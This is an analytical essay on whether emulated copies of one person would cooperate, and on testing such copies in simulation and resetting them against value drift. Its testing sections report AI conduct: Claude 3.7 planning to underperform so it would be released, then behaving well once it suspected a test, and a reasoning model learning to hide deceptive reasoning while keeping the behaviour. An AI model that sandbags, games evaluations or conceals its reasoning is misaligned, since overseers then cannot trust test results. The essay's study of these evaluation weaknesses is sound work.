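Identical twins are the closest thing to copies that researchers can study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by exploiting the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both exploit than if both cooperate. Identical twins cooperated more often and sustained their cooperation better over the game. The result fits the biological idea that relatives help each other in proportion to the genes they share. It doesn't show that genes act directly, because identical twins also tend to be closer to each other and more alike in intelligence, and Segal and Hershberger examined both as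 possible explanations.

Identical twins also worked together better than fraternal twins in other experiments. In Nancy Segal's *Cooperation, Competition, and Altruism within Twin Sets* (1984), 94% of identical pairs of children completed a puzzle together, compared with 46% of fraternal pairs, though the sample had few fraternal pairs. In *Tacit Coordination in Monozygotic Twins, Dizygotic Twins and Virtual Twins* (2008), Segal and colleagues tested whether pairs could settle on the same answer without talking. Identical twins did better than both fraternal twins and unrelated children of the same age raised as siblings.

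Hanson expects copies to strive to be different because, he says, identical twins differ more when they live together, but he gave no source for this. James Shields's *Monozygotic Twins Brought Up Apart and Brought Up Together* (1962) found such an effect for extraversion, with a correlation of 0.61 between twins raised apart and 0.42 between those raised together. But Thomas Bouchard and colleagues, in *Sources of Human Psychological Differences* (1990), found almost no difference across a broad set of personality scales, with average correlations of about 0.50 apart and 0.49 together, and twins raised together were more alike in IQ. The effect Hanson relies on is at best small and limited to some traits. It may also occur only between people who see each other every day, in which case a clan whose members seldom meet would largely avoid it.

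Identical twins share genes but live separate lives from birth. Two copies of Judith share 46 years of memories, including the secrets she has never told anyone, and each learned only this morning that the other exists. Studies of twins raised apart separate the effects of genes from those of shared experience, but they do so by removing the common past that copies have in full. In Segal, Hershberger and Arad's *Meeting One's Twin* (2003), most reunited twins felt closer to the twin they had recently met than to the unrelated siblings they had grown up with, which suggests that closeness doesn't depend on a shared childhood. The study doesn't show whether a fully shared past would add to that closeness. It could make two Judiths trust each other more, since each knows how the other has behaved when nobody was watching. But it also leaves both of them wanting the same partnership and remembering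 the same husband, a position no pair of twins has ever been in.

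## Why identical minds may still fail to cooperate

Two copies of Judith who both want the partnership have the same wish, word for word, but only one of them can get it. Shulman expects that a clan could make any number of copies with "stable identical motivations", who could then solve collective problems without courts. Whether he is right depends on what is identical, because that phrase could mean three different things.

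Copies may share self-centred goals, such as "I want to be the one who carries on", where "I" refers to a different person for each copy. They may share goals for the world, such as the shipping client winning its case or at least one Judith carrying on, which stay the same whoever holds them. They may also share a way of reasoning, so that the same facts lead them to the same decision whatever they want. Copying reproduces all three. Two new Judiths agree about politics and the merits of a lease, but each also has all of Judith's self-centred goals, which can put them in direct conflict.

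Suppose a firm starts two copies, B and C, from A, who is Judith as she was at nine on Monday. On Friday the firm will have hardware for only one copy. The managers plan to toss a coin, but a copy who spends Thursday lobbying them can raise her chance of being kept to 90% if the other does nothing. If both lobby, there is a 10% chance that the managers lose patience and end them both. Otherwise the managers toss the coin as planned.

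| On Thursday | B's chance of carrying on | C's chance of carrying on | Chance that some Judith carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lobbies | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Only B lobbies | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Only C lobbies | 10% | 90% | 100% |
| Both lobby | 45% | 45% | 90% |

If each copy wants to be the survivor, both will lobby. Lobbying raises B's chance of surviving from 50% to 90% if C doesn't lobby, and from 10% to 45% if C does. The same is true of C, so each ends up with a 45% chance instead of the 50% they would have had if neither had lobbied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would be just as bad between strangers. If each copy cared only that some Judith carries on, neither would have a reason to lobby.

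### Deciding alike

While drafting her email to the managers, B might realise that C is probably drafting the same one. If they are bound to act alike, only the outcomes in the first and last rows of the table are possible, and 50% is better than 45%. B should therefore not send the email, and should expect C not to send hers.

Philosophers usually discuss this argument with money at stake. In the version that *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* reproduces, an agent and her twin sit in separate rooms, knowing that they reason in the same way. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000, and if both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

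*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) connected this game with a puzzle that Nozick had published ten years earlier. In Newcomb's problem, a person may take either an opaque box alone or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to leave the $1,000, and nothing if he expected her to take it. Lewis pointed out that the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on whether the million is there. He added that the best way to predict what somebody will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch. A twin in the other room is such a replica, so each player in the twins' game faces a Newcomb problem with the other player as the predictor.

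On evidential decision theory, a person should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. B's cooperating is good news because it suggests that C is cooperating too. On causal decision theory, she should consider only what her act causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims at a good outcome, not at evidence of one. B's choice has no effect on C, who has decided or will decide in another room, and whatever C does, B gets $1,000 more by defecting. Lewis accepted this reasoning and held that defecting is rational however alike the partners are, even if they are certain to decide alike.

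Leslie (1991) thought that Lewis had failed to accept the force of his own points. Leslie imagines a universe whose other half contains his exact double. If he wants a bird killed there, he only has to throw a stone at the matching bird here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it as good as real causation for getting things done. Philosophers remain divided. In the 2020 survey, 39.0% would take both boxes and 31.2% only one, according to the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*.

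*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends causal decision theory, with an exception that matters for emulations. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts, so someone facing Newcomb's problem couldn't tell whether she was the real chooser or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the money to be there, and causal decision theory then favours taking one box. Neal still recommends defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. The exception seems to require that the simulated chooser want the real one to get the money, so it would not help a copy who cares only about herself.

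Douglas Hofstadter started from the idea that reasoning is universal. In a column reprinted in 1985, he compared the players to a schoolgirl and a schoolboy in different states who each divide 507 by 13. If she gets 39, she can be sure that he will too, without communicating with him. Similarly, he argued, ideal reasoners in a symmetrical situation must all reach the same answer, so each need only ask which answer is better if everyone gives it. He called people who reason this way, and count on one another to do so, "superrational". Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, describes his test of the idea on twenty friends, each of whom sent in one move against the other nineteen. Each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six cooperators got $15 each. He complained that the cooperators had cooperated for the wrong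 reasons. One had tossed a coin, and another did not want a magazine to name him as a defector.

Hofstadter's friends had good reason to doubt that they all thought alike. Fresh copies of one person would not, but their likeness only guarantees that they take the same side on whether it is rational to cooperate with someone who thinks as you do. Copies of Hofstadter would cooperate with each other, while copies of Lewis would all defect. Human twins do cooperate more than strangers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* finds no suggestion that arguments like these are the reason.

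Language models provide some evidence of how non-human reasoners respond to being told they are alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, ten times in each condition, and gave each a score for its similarity to its partner. When similarity was not mentioned, eight of the nine defected almost every time. As the score rose from 0% to 100%, six models went from always defecting to always cooperating, mostly switching over between 60% and 80%. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at a score of 80% and in none at 100%. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and seldom the good of both players. The models seem to have responded to the claim of similarity rather than similarity itself, since Claude and a Gemini model also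 responded to scores that were random noise. A clan whose members reasoned this way could be cheated by anyone who could pass for a copy.

### After the copies' days have differed

B and C start to differ as soon as they get different phone calls, so the argument from likeness has to work without certainty that they will act alike. Lewis calculated how much likeness it needs. Let *p* be B's estimate of the chance that C acts as B does, whichever way B acts. In the twins' game, cooperating is worth an average of *p* × $1,000,000 to B, and defecting is worth $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Cooperating is better once *p* exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss, so a poor replica might be enough. In general, the threshold is (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the small prize divided by the large one.

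Cooperation is unusually easy to justify in the twins' game because the temptation to defect is so small. In the lobbying contest, B's chance in percentage points is 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*) if she refrains and 45*p* + 90(1 − *p*) if she lobbies, so refraining is better only if *p* exceeds 80/85, or about 94%. The more a copy can gain by beating the other, the more alike the two must be for the argument to work, and for most people survival would be about the largest prize possible.

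The copies need to be alike in how they decide. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), a paper on decision theory, makes no distinction between an exact copy and one who merely acts the same in every relevant situation. Two copies of Judith could therefore spend a month on different cases and still meet this condition. But they could also fail it after a day if something that happened that day affects the choice. Suppose a manager praises B. B now thinks she will probably win without lobbying, while C, who has heard nothing, thinks she had better write the lobbying email. They have reasoned in the same way from different information and done opposite things. B can still ask which rule would be best if both copies followed it, but she has to work it out without knowing what has happened to C.

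The problem grows with the number of copies. Kundu and colleagues model players who expect similar partners to change course with them, and prove a limit on how far a stable pattern of play can fall below the best one in which everybody acts alike. The limit is a share 1 − *b*^(*n* − 1) of the gap between a player's best and worst possible payoffs, where *b* is the likeness between any two players and *n* is the number of players. With a likeness of 99%, two players can lose at most 1% of that gap. For a hundred players the limit is 63%, so the proof doesn't rule out large losses.

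Sometimes, though, copies need to act differently, and their likeness makes that harder. In Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma, twenty reasoners are each offered a billion dollars for being the only one to reply. If they all decide alike, either everyone replies or nobody does, and nobody is paid. Hofstadter's solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one chosen number comes up, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one will reply. Twenty copies of Judith who hear the same telephone ring have the same problem. They would also need a source of randomness outside their own minds, since identical emulations with identical inputs would pick the same "random" number. A simpler solution is for the system to number the copies when it starts them and let number one answer.

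The die creates a temptation that the numbering doesn't. If Judith number seven knows that number one is going to reply, she gains nothing by replying too. But a reasoner who rolls badly still has a 38% chance that nobody else rolled well, so she might win a billion dollars by breaking her word. Hofstadter's answer was that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. For people with less resolve, he also suggested a button that rolls the die and sends the reply only if the roll calls for it, leaving them no chance to reconsider.

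### Agreeing before the split

Someone who refuses to cooperate with her twin may still want to bind both copies before they exist. At one minute to nine, A expects to become both B and C, and any change she makes to her character now will affect how both behave. If she can make them refrain from lobbying, each has a 50% chance instead of 45%. This is consistent with causal decision theory, because A's decision causally affects both copies.

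A comment on the essay *Can you control the past* points out that a causal reasoner who rewrites her own decision rule will go on neglecting correlations that existed before she rewrote it. If Judith commits to the new rule on Monday, she will cooperate with copies made from her on Tuesday but still defect against one made the previous month, even if she is sure that copy adopted the same rule on the same Monday for the same reasons. As with training for loyalty, the commitment covers the whole clan only if its founder makes it before she is copied.

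Copies can also make an agreement just after the split, while none of them can tell which one she is. In the first minute B does not know whether the managers will come to favour her, so a promise not to lobby is as good for her as it is for C. *Against Self-Location* (2024) describes a similar case in which five copies wake up and have to bet on a number that each was given before waking. If they want the largest total winnings for all five, they should bet as though each were equally likely to be any of the five, but if they give some copies' winnings more weight, they should bet as though they were more likely to be those copies. Not knowing who they are makes the copies impartial, but it doesn't settle how they should share. If one Judith is going to run for a year and the other for a week, they still have to decide whether to divide their money equally or in proportion to running time.

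A copy who agrees to end if she loses a coin toss would gain by breaking the agreement once she has lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem for players who can see each other's intentions, since it is unclear why a player would carry out an intention if she benefits from ignoring it. The usual human remedy is a contract with a penalty, but a fine means nothing to a copy who is about to end. Computer programs can do better. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote some that examine an opponent's code and cooperate if it would cooperate in return, including with copies of themselves. Nobody could tell from the connection strengths in an emulated brain whether the emulated person would keep a promise, but a clan could run her saved state in staged situations to see what she does.

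A simpler solution would be to take the decision away from the copies, as Hofstadter's button does. The firm's system could toss the coin and stop the loser at once, or the managers could agree to delete, unread, anything either copy writes on Thursday. B and C then wouldn't need to trust each other, but they would have to trust whoever runs the machines. The system may also stop a copy who no longer consents, which again raises the question of what her consent on Monday was worth.

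### Caring about the other copy

If B didn't want to win at C's expense, nobody would have to enforce anything. Shulman expects A to train her copies to care equally about each other, and the lobbying contest shows what a selfish A would gain from this. She ranks the rows of the table by the sum of the two chances, which is 100 in the first three rows and 90 in the last. If A leaves her copies as selfish as she is, they will end up in the last row.

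How much the copies must care about each other depends on the game. Suppose B counts a gain to C as worth a fraction *w* of the same gain to herself. With the payoffs that Hofstadter used ($3 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $5 for a lone defector and nothing for the cooperator), B will cooperate whatever C does once *w* reaches two-thirds. In the lobbying contest, if C refrains, B scores 50 + 50*w* by refraining and 90 + 10*w* by lobbying. She therefore lobbies unless *w* is 1, because lobbying transfers the chance of survival from C to her point for point. If *w* is between about 0.78 and 1, B would also refrain if C lobbied. Each copy then wants to do the opposite of what the other does, which is hard for identical minds to arrange.

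In Shulman's argument, A passes her own preferences on to her copies, whatever those are. If A expects B to keep the husband and the house, and cares twice as much about that future as about C's, then by the same reasoning she would make both copies value B twice as much as C, and C would willingly serve B. Shulman's superorganism also requires more than mutual care. A copy who values C's life as much as her own would give up an hour so that C could have two, but she has no particular reason to die so that the clan can win a contract.

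It is also unclear whether copies would keep caring about one another. A copy who helps another remembers the sacrifice but not the benefit, so she would tend to learn from experience to stop helping. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that Shulman pictures a mind's values as something like a small file that is very easy to copy throughout a large system. Hanson doubts that values can be separated so neatly from the rest of a mind. If they can't, a copy who spends a year learning to negotiate may come to want slightly different things as a result.

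### Same aims, different knowledge

Suppose that A succeeds completely, and B and C care about nothing except their client's money. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner defined a team as people who share one goal but have different information, and asked what rule each member should follow. In an invented case, the client has a claim that B must file in London and C in Singapore by the same deadline, with no time to confer. Each has read a different document, and each document has an 80% chance of being good, independently of the other. If both file to fight, the client gains $100,000 if both documents are good and loses $100,000 otherwise. If both file to settle, the client neither gains nor loses. If their filings contradict each other, the client loses $50,000.

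| Rule the copies follow | Client's average gain |
|---|---|
| Both settle | $0 |
| Both fight | $28,000 |
| B fights only if her document is good, C always fights | $38,000 |
| Each fights only if her own document is good | $48,000 |
| Each has read both documents, and they fight only if both are good | $64,000 |

Without conferring, the best the copies can do is $48,000. They miss the other $16,000 because they have read different things, and no amount of loyalty would recover it. A message would, and sending one would be easy with two copies and two documents. But if each of a thousand copies had something to tell every other, they would have to send 999,000 messages, and most copies wouldn't know which of their documents mattered to whom.

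The copies could also do much worse than $48,000. If C expects B to settle, she should settle too, since fighting alone would cost the client $50,000, and B should settle if she expects C to. Both would then be doing their best for the client, given what they expect, and the client would get nothing. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson makes the general point that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He grants that copies of one intensely trained emulation would share values more easily and so could coordinate a bit better.

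Small doubts can do similar damage in a large group. In a game that Hofstadter credits to his friend Bob Wolf, each of twenty people has a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter noticed that a person who wavers slightly will suspect that the others are wavering too, which gives her more reason to push, and so on until everyone pushes. A selfish player should refrain only if she thinks each of the others is at least 89% likely to refrain. For players who care only about the group's total winnings, the threshold is about 76%. So a shared goal makes the slide into pushing less likely but doesn't rule it out.

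Differences of belief are harder to remove than differences of information, because a copy can send a document but not the judgement she formed over a month of dealing with somebody. Suppose B has spent that month with a client who bluffs, and C with one who meant every threat. They may read the same letter and disagree about whether to go to trial. Devotion to the client could make this worse, because B might hide a document from C if she believes that C would misread it. A selfish copy would have no reason to do this.

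A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought that members of a superorganism need to share only one value, a willingness to put its needs, as a particular chain of command expresses them, above their own lives and desires. Copies with that value could disagree about the trial and still file matching papers. In the example above, however, the best order a superior can give without reading either document is for both copies to fight. This earns the client $28,000 on average, $20,000 less than the client would get if B and C had no orders.

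## How copies could be tested in simulation and reset before they change

Judith's clan can rely on its members to obey only if it knows how a Judith behaves when she has to give something up to obey. A human employer guesses at this from references and a trial period, and the employee knows she is being tested. A clan that has Judith's saved state can start a copy, put her in an awkward situation and watch what she does. It can then start another copy who has no memory of the test.

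### Testing a saved state

Shulman proposed testing copies in simulation as a way to produce emulations "with trusted motivations". Suppose Judith's clan needs members to manage its savings. It saves her state on Sunday evening and starts 10,000 copies from it, each of whom believes she has come in on Monday to work on the accounts. Over the next two hours, a stranger offers one copy $50,000 for the passwords, and another gets a call from a sister copy who wants help hiding a mistake. Testers record what each copy does and monitor her software as she decides. If the copies behave well, the clan concludes that the Sunday state is loyal and ends the copies it tested.

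The clan then starts fresh copies from the same state to do the real work. Nobody has tested these copies, but they begin identical to the ones who passed. Shulman adds that each working copy would agree to end after a limited time, before her experiences could change what she cares about.

Identical copies with identical inputs behave identically unless the software adds random noise, so testers could run a scene twice and change one detail, such as whether the stranger mentions Judith's husband. The two runs would match until the mention, which must therefore cause every later difference. Psychologists can't do this with a human subject, who would remember the first trial during the second. But without added noise, running one scene 10,000 times with identical inputs amounts to a single test, so testers would need scenes that differ about as much as real working days do.

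It is less clear what testers would learn from the software. Hanson suggests that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity. Two copies of Judith have the most closely matched brains available, so a tester from the clan might feel some of what the copy felt when she heard the offer. But excitement could be temptation or alarm, and a copy's mood on one day is poor evidence of what she would do under pressure months later.

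In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon compares the possibilities of testing and resetting copies with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that inmates never know whether a guard is watching. Anyone who can test a person, restart her from the beginning and test her again could place her in a tightly defined role and predict her behaviour far better than a prison could.

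### What testers can infer from a clean record

Suppose the 10,000 copies each face a different temptation and none of them gives in. If the true rate of betrayal were 3 in 10,000, this result would still occur about 5% of the time, since 0.9997^10,000 is roughly 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clan can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 10,000. If it starts a million working copies and each meets one temptation of this kind, as many as 300 may betray it.

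More tests would narrow the gap but cost more. At $5 an hour, a two-hour test costs $10 in hardware for the copy. Somebody also has to play the stranger. Hanson expects intelligent simulated characters to be too expensive for most virtual reality, so a realistic scene may need a second emulation for another $10. The 10,000 tests would then cost $200,000. To bring the upper limit down to one betrayal in a million, the clan would need about three million clean tests, costing $60 million. It could spread that cost over every later copy made from the same state.

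This calculation assumes that a disloyal copy gives in at random, whether or not anyone is watching. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, examine that assumption for AI systems, where a company tests one copy of a program and deploys another. Their example is a coding assistant with an even chance of being "misaligned", meaning it prefers to write insecure code once deployed. If a misaligned assistant writes insecure code 1% of the time in every setting, then after 1,000 clean tests the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000. The table applies the same starting odds to Judith's Sunday state and adds two cases in which a disloyal copy can recognise tests and behaves well in those she recognises.

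| If the state is disloyal, its copies | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Chance that a state which passed is disloyal |
|---|---|---|
| betray 1% of the time and never spot a test | 0.004% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| betray 1% of the time but spot nine tests in ten | 37% | 27% |
| spot every test | 100% | 50% |

In the last row the clan has learned nothing from its thousand tests.

Kovařík and colleagues list cases in which a system behaved differently under test without any clever reasoning. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected an emissions test and switched to a cleaner mode during it. Wilke and colleagues bred digital organisms (small programs that copy themselves) and tried to keep out fast replicators by checking replication rates in particular episodes. The surviving organisms replicated slowly in those episodes and fast in all others. Kovařík and colleagues also print the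 written reasoning of Claude 3.7, a language model made by Anthropic. The model planned to give some wrong answers, because a document stated that a high score would prevent its release. It then wrote that this looked like a test of ethical behaviour and gave the right answers. Anyone who saw only the answers would have recorded good conduct. One transcript from a language model is weak evidence about emulated people, but people are at least as good at noticing when someone is testing them.

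The 2026 paper *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* makes the general point that testing in simulated environments relies on the agent being unable to tell them from the real world. Judith's clan has an advantage because every copy comes to her test fresh. If she notices something odd about the stranger's accent, the testers can fix it and run the scene again with a copy who has never heard the original. But they depend on the copy admitting what gave the scene away, and a disloyal one has good reason to keep quiet.

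### Copies who suspect a test

In Hanson's book, emulations agree to sometimes be placed in simulations that they cannot tell from reality while inside. Each simulation usually serves several purposes at once, so an emulation in an unusual situation suspects that it is staged, which makes her especially loyal and reliable there.

Shulman's testers would want a copy in a test to think the situation is real, whereas Hanson's clan would want a copy at work to think she may be in a test. If she can't tell the two settings apart, she will be equally suspicious in both, so the clan can predict from the tests how she will behave at work. But it still won't know why she behaves that way, and a copy who refuses bribes only because they might be staged will accept the first one she can be sure is genuine.

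Suppose a copy is 99% sure she is in a test. If she takes the bribe, she has a 1% chance of winning the prize and a 99% chance of receiving the penalty, so she gains on average only if the prize is worth more than 99 times the penalty. At 90% certainty, the prize must be worth more than nine times the penalty, and at 50% it need only exceed the penalty.

A well-informed copy will be 99% sure that a bribe offer is staged only if the clan stages 99 offers for every genuine one. Suppose genuine bribes turn up once in 10,000 working hours, and each staged offer uses an hour of hardware for the copy and another for whoever plays the stranger. The 99 staged offers then add about 2% to the hardware bill, which a clan on subsistence wages could afford but would notice. But if the temptation came once in every 12-hour working day, as the chance to pad a bill might, the staged offers would use over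 16 times as much hardware as the work. The method therefore suits rare temptations, and the clan has to deal with padded bills in another way, such as auditing.

The clan also has to keep its copies unsure whether they are in a test. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?* argues against a similar proposal for controlling a very capable AI, because the AI would become very confident that it had left its synthetic environment. Reality would be the first environment that explained everything it had ever seen. Judith is easier to keep in doubt, because her real office is a virtual room that a test can match exactly, and a task copy has only two hours to look for flaws. She might still discover a test by phoning the stranger's company or looking up a case that the testers forgot to include.

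Hanson expects that emulations can verify whom they are dealing with in most situations. Inside a simulation, though, the people running it control the copy's tools for checking signatures and can make a forged signature look valid. A copy who knows this can't fully trust a genuine signature either. This doubt helps the clan when a real thief approaches her but hurts it when a real client sends an urgent and unusual instruction.

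Fifteen years before his book, Hanson argued that suspicion of this kind has quite different effects. Hanson (2001), in *How To Live In A Simulation*, imagines someone at a party that future people have simulated for a guest's amusement. The simulation may last one night and include only the building. If so, she will never retire and Ethiopia does not exist, so she has less reason to save for retirement or help the poor there. He wrote that people should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds they might be in, and that, all else being equal, those who might be simulated should care less about others and live more for today.

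This reasoning could be dangerous in Judith's case. Suppose she finds apparent evidence that a client's ship is unsafe. If she is 99% sure that the ship and its crew don't exist, she may give a warning only a hundredth of the value it seems to have. Hanson's 2001 essay also suggests how the two effects fit together, since he advises people to live in ways their simulators would find praiseworthy if those simulators might reward and punish them. Judith knows roughly what her simulators want. She will warn the crew if she thinks the testers are looking for conscientiousness, and perhaps not if she thinks they are looking for discretion. Either way she is trying to please the testers, who may not want what a real crew needs.

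### Penalties for a copy who is about to end

The 99-to-1 calculation works only if the copy has something to lose. A fine or dismissal doesn't matter to a task copy who is about to end, and if the clan ends her at ten instead of eleven, she loses only an hour.

If she faces no penalty for accepting an offer in a test, her suspicion that this is a test doesn't matter. She will end at eleven in a test whatever she does, so if she is purely selfish, her choice matters only in the one case in a hundred where the stranger is real. She should then take any offer that would be worth taking if it were genuine.

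The clan could promise a copy retirement and withdraw it if she betrays anyone. Based on figures derived from Hanson's scenario, a retired fast copy might experience another 9 to 18 hours before the era of emulations ends. If the penalty is losing 18 hours, a copy who is 99% sure she is in a test will refuse any offer worth less than about 74 days of life. A thief who can smuggle her out and run her for a year will still win her over, because a year exceeds that threshold.

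A threat of torture would deter even a copy who cared only about herself. But the clan would also have to torture copies who betrayed it only in simulated tests, or well-informed copies would stop believing the threat. People with a choice would not let such a clan copy them.

The remaining penalties fall on people other than the copy. The clan can stop using the Sunday state, dismiss the original Judith or leave the husband without her income. Suppose the original thinks losing her position would be as bad as losing 2,000 hours of her life, and the copy cares about the original's losses a tenth as much as about her own. The penalty then counts as 200 hours to the copy, and if she is 99% sure the offer is a test, she will refuse any prize worth less than 19,800 hours, or more than two years of continuous life. So when a test is likely, even a little concern for the original can lead a copy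 to refuse a large prize. But if the copies are indifferent to one another, the clan can't create that concern by running more simulations. The argument from likeness may help, because a copy who takes the offer should expect many of her sisters to take it too, which makes the original much more likely to lose her position.

### Resetting copies before they drift

Value drift is the change in a copy's goals or loyalties as her experience departs from her template's. If each week of running time gives a copy a 1% chance of changing in some way that matters to the clan, the chance that she has changed after 50 weeks is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If the clan instead resets her every week, by replacing her with a fresh copy from the saved state, the chance that the running copy has changed never goes above 1%. These figures assume that the risk builds up evenly with running time.

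| Running time since the saved state | Chance that a copy has changed | Changed copies in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.012% | 120 |
| 1 day | 0.14% | 1,400 |
| 1 week | 1% | 10,000 |
| 10 weeks | 10% | 96,000 |
| 50 weeks | 40% | 395,000 |

In a large clan, then, even weekly resets leave thousands of changed copies at work by the end of the week. The steady rate is also a simplification, because people tend to change their loyalties after particular events, such as an insult or a new friendship, and some of those events would reach many copies on the same day.

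If a clan resets its copies, it doesn't have to find out which ones have changed. In his reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that when parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values may evolve separately, and that detecting and eliminating the differences might be quite expensive. Testing is indeed expensive, because to see how a copy behaves after a year, the testers have to run her for a year. At a thousand times human speed this takes under nine hours of clock time, but the hardware still costs $5 for each of 8,760 hours, or $43,800 per copy. Ten thousand such tests would cost $438 million, against $100,000 of hardware for 10,000 copies who run for two hours. As an example of a change that short tests can miss, Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers, which accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them after a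 firmware update, with the change timed to start several months later.

A reset also erases whatever the copy has learned. Suppose Judith gets 0.5% better at her work each week. After 50 weeks, a continuing Judith is 28% better than a freshly reset one, and over the whole period she produces about 13% more. She is also, on average, about 21 percentage points more likely to have changed. The extra output and the added risk balance if a changed copy does harm worth about 64% of an ordinary week's output each week she continues. The clan should therefore reset a copy who could empty its savings, but not one whose worst likely fault is becoming lazy or asking for better terms. These figures ignore the hours a fresh Judith would spend reading notes every Monday.

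The clan could try to keep what a copy has learned by testing the changed copy. It would save Judith's state after a year, run 10,000 new copies of it through two-hour scenes for $200,000, and make that state the template if they passed. A 28% improvement in a lawyer whose hardware costs $43,800 a year is worth about $12,400 a year, so the tests pay for themselves in a year if about 16 copies use the new state. They don't pay for themselves if only one copy will use the experience, and testing a million separately adapted copies would cost $200 billion. The clan would therefore have a few tested templates and discard most of what its members learned. Hanson makes a similar objection to the whole scheme, that a single version may be the best on average across tasks but much worse at each task than the best emulation for it.

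Some changes of loyalty are improvements, so a clan that resets its members every week also preserves any mistakes that were in their values when it saved them. Suppose Judith learns on Thursday that the clan's largest client is poisoning a river, and decides she can no longer work for it. The clan treats this as drift, and on Monday it replaces her with a saved copy that doesn't know about the poisoning. Salamon jokes that if someone feels differently after a while, one can "reboot from disk", and adds that Big Brother could use the same trick to keep people's goals in a particular arrangement.

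### Flaws that every copy shares

The limit of 300 betrayals in a million rests on the assumption that failures are scattered. But every copy shares any weakness in the saved state, and the tests may have missed one because no scene happened to touch it. Suppose Judith would do almost anything for a man who reminded her of her dead father. The clan would lose a few passwords a year if such men approached her copies at random, but it would lose everything if somebody discovered the weakness and sent such a man to every copy on the same morning.

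A thief with a stolen copy of the Sunday state can search for such a weakness the same way the clan does. He can run thousands of staged conversations, keep the one that works and repeat it with the real copies, who will respond much as the stolen one did. He needs only one approach that works, while the clan has to find them all. The clan could use templates from several different people for its most sensitive work, so that no single approach would succeed with everyone, but it would then have to test each template.

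The tests may also cover the wrong situations. Testers can easily stage a bribe because everybody knows what one looks like. They would find it harder to stage a two-year friendship with a rival's negotiator, or a kind of fraud that nobody has invented yet. Copies who manage more money than any lawyer ever has would face temptations that Judith never met in her 46 years as a human, and the testers would have to guess at those too.

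Repeated testing leaves behind the flaws that are hardest to find. Suppose researchers alter a thousand copies to improve them, and 900 turn out loyal, 90 disloyal and easy to catch, and 10 disloyal and good at spotting tests. One round of testing cuts the disloyal share from 10% to about 1%. Further rounds of the same kind remove none of the other 10, because they pass every time. If alertness also makes them better lawyers, one of them may well become the next template. Observing the software helps only until researchers start using what they observe to choose which copies to keep. Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised one of its reasoning models for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to hide the signs but kept the behaviour.

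### Testers who think alike

Judith's clan will be tempted to use copies of Judith as testers, because they are cheap and discreet and know what she is ashamed of and what she secretly wants. But the copy being tested knows the testers equally well. She can often predict the test by asking herself how she would design a test of her own honesty.

Testers copied from Judith will also share her errors of judgement. Suppose a tester from any clan misses one disloyal copy in ten. Two testers from unrelated clans, whose mistakes are independent, would both miss only one in a hundred. Two Judiths who overlook the same things would still miss one in ten, and so would fifty of them. If Judith has always believed that a small kickback between friends is harmless, a panel of Judiths will consider a copy who takes one honest.

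Outside testers would notice the kickback, but they would also learn the clan's secrets and weaknesses, which would be very valuable to a rival. The clan could hire task copies from another clan, allow them to report only "pass" or "fail", and end them afterwards. Shulman suggests using teams drawn from several groups, and regularly reset to saved states, for the larger task of inspecting compliance with treaties.

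The clan also has to test the testers, since a disloyal one could approve other disloyal copies. The clan could slip in copies from a state it knows to be disloyal and see whether the testers catch them. This would measure how often the testers miss a kind of disloyalty the clan has already discovered.

### What the clan owes the copies it tests

Ten thousand two-hour tests involve 20,000 hours of experience, or about 2.3 years, and end 10,000 copies. The three million tests needed for the stricter limit involve 685 years of experience. If the copies feel anything, much of that time is unpleasant, because the most useful scenes are the cruellest. For example, to find out whether Judith would hand over the passwords to save her husband, a clan has to make a copy of her believe that he is in danger.

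Psychologists who deceive volunteers normally explain the deception afterwards, and the volunteers go home. Testers could explain everything to the copy in her last few minutes, but she may find little comfort in learning that her husband was never in danger if she is also told that she is about to end. They could let her retire instead. Retiring a fast worker in Hanson's fast-growing economy costs about $5.30, so retiring 10,000 copies would add $53,000 to a $200,000 round of tests. The retired copies would remember the scenes, so the clan would have to keep them away from anyone it planned to test later.

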